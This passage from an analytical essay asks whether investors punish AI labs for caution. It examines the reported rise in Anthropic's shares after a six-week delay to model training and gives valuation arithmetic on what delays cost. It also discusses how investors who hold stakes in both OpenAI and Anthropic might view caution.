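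Several other things could have moved Anthropic's shares. According to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean report on the day's trading, they had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, and Alphabet, which owns part of Anthropic, rose 7.4%. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because the encryption finding suggested that its models were powerful, rather than because the company was being cautious.

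Studies of two environmental events in the forest-products industry found no significant price reaction. The researcher attributed this to a lack of surprise, other market news and uncertainty about whether these were the right events to study. All three problems apply to Anthropic. Its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, the encryption story was circulating, and the same essay by Amodei also proposed new AI laws. The shares had also traded on only six days before the announcement, and had risen 10.98% on the last of them, so nobody could tell how much they moved on a normal day.

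The episode counts against the strong claim that investors sell any lab that slows down. If they had considered a six-week delay a disaster, the shares would probably not have risen 16%, even with good news elsewhere. But the episode can't show whether the shares would have risen more without the delay.

### The case that investors punish caution

SAN also described how a listing could work against a careful lab. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe, even if Anthropic had been right to wait.

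Investors who bought Anthropic's shares were paying for very fast growth. Rolfes calculated that even the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least seven times the annual rate Anthropic expected to reach by the end of June. A company with that much future growth in its share price has a lot to lose from falling behind.

Suppose a careful lab released every model six weeks later, and all its profits arrived six weeks late. At the 12% yearly return that Rolfes assumed shareholders would want, the delay would reduce the lab's value by about 1.3%, or $13 billion for the careful lab in the worked example. That is less than the $20 billion that care is worth to fully informed investors, but much more than the $2 billion it is worth to investors who have only a noisy scorecard. If rivals also permanently took customers worth another 1%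 of the lab's value, the total loss would be about $23 billion, and even fully informed investors would prefer the careless lab.

Amodei said that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) mentions both the move and the delay in its headline summary. Shareholders can easily see that the company is losing time and has fewer people building models, while the benefit is avoiding an accident that might never have happened anyway.

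When a lab says it needs more time to secure a model, investors may also suspect that someone has tried to steal it or that a test went badly. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay, but investors can't easily check that. For a while, they may be unable to distinguish a careful lab that delays before anything goes wrong from a careless lab that is dealing with an accident. They could use an audit to tell the two apart, so better information might lead them to penalise caution less.

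There is still no clear example of investors marking down a lab for caution. The six-week delay postponed the start of training, months before any product would go on sale. Investors might react differently if a lab held back a finished model while a rival sold one just as good.

A fund that holds similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic has less reason to object to one lab's caution, because it loses little when a customer leaves one for the other. That caution should therefore cost the roughly 90 firms that have backed both labs less than it costs other investors. But there is no public sign that any of these firms has offered a lab a better price or better terms for being cautious.
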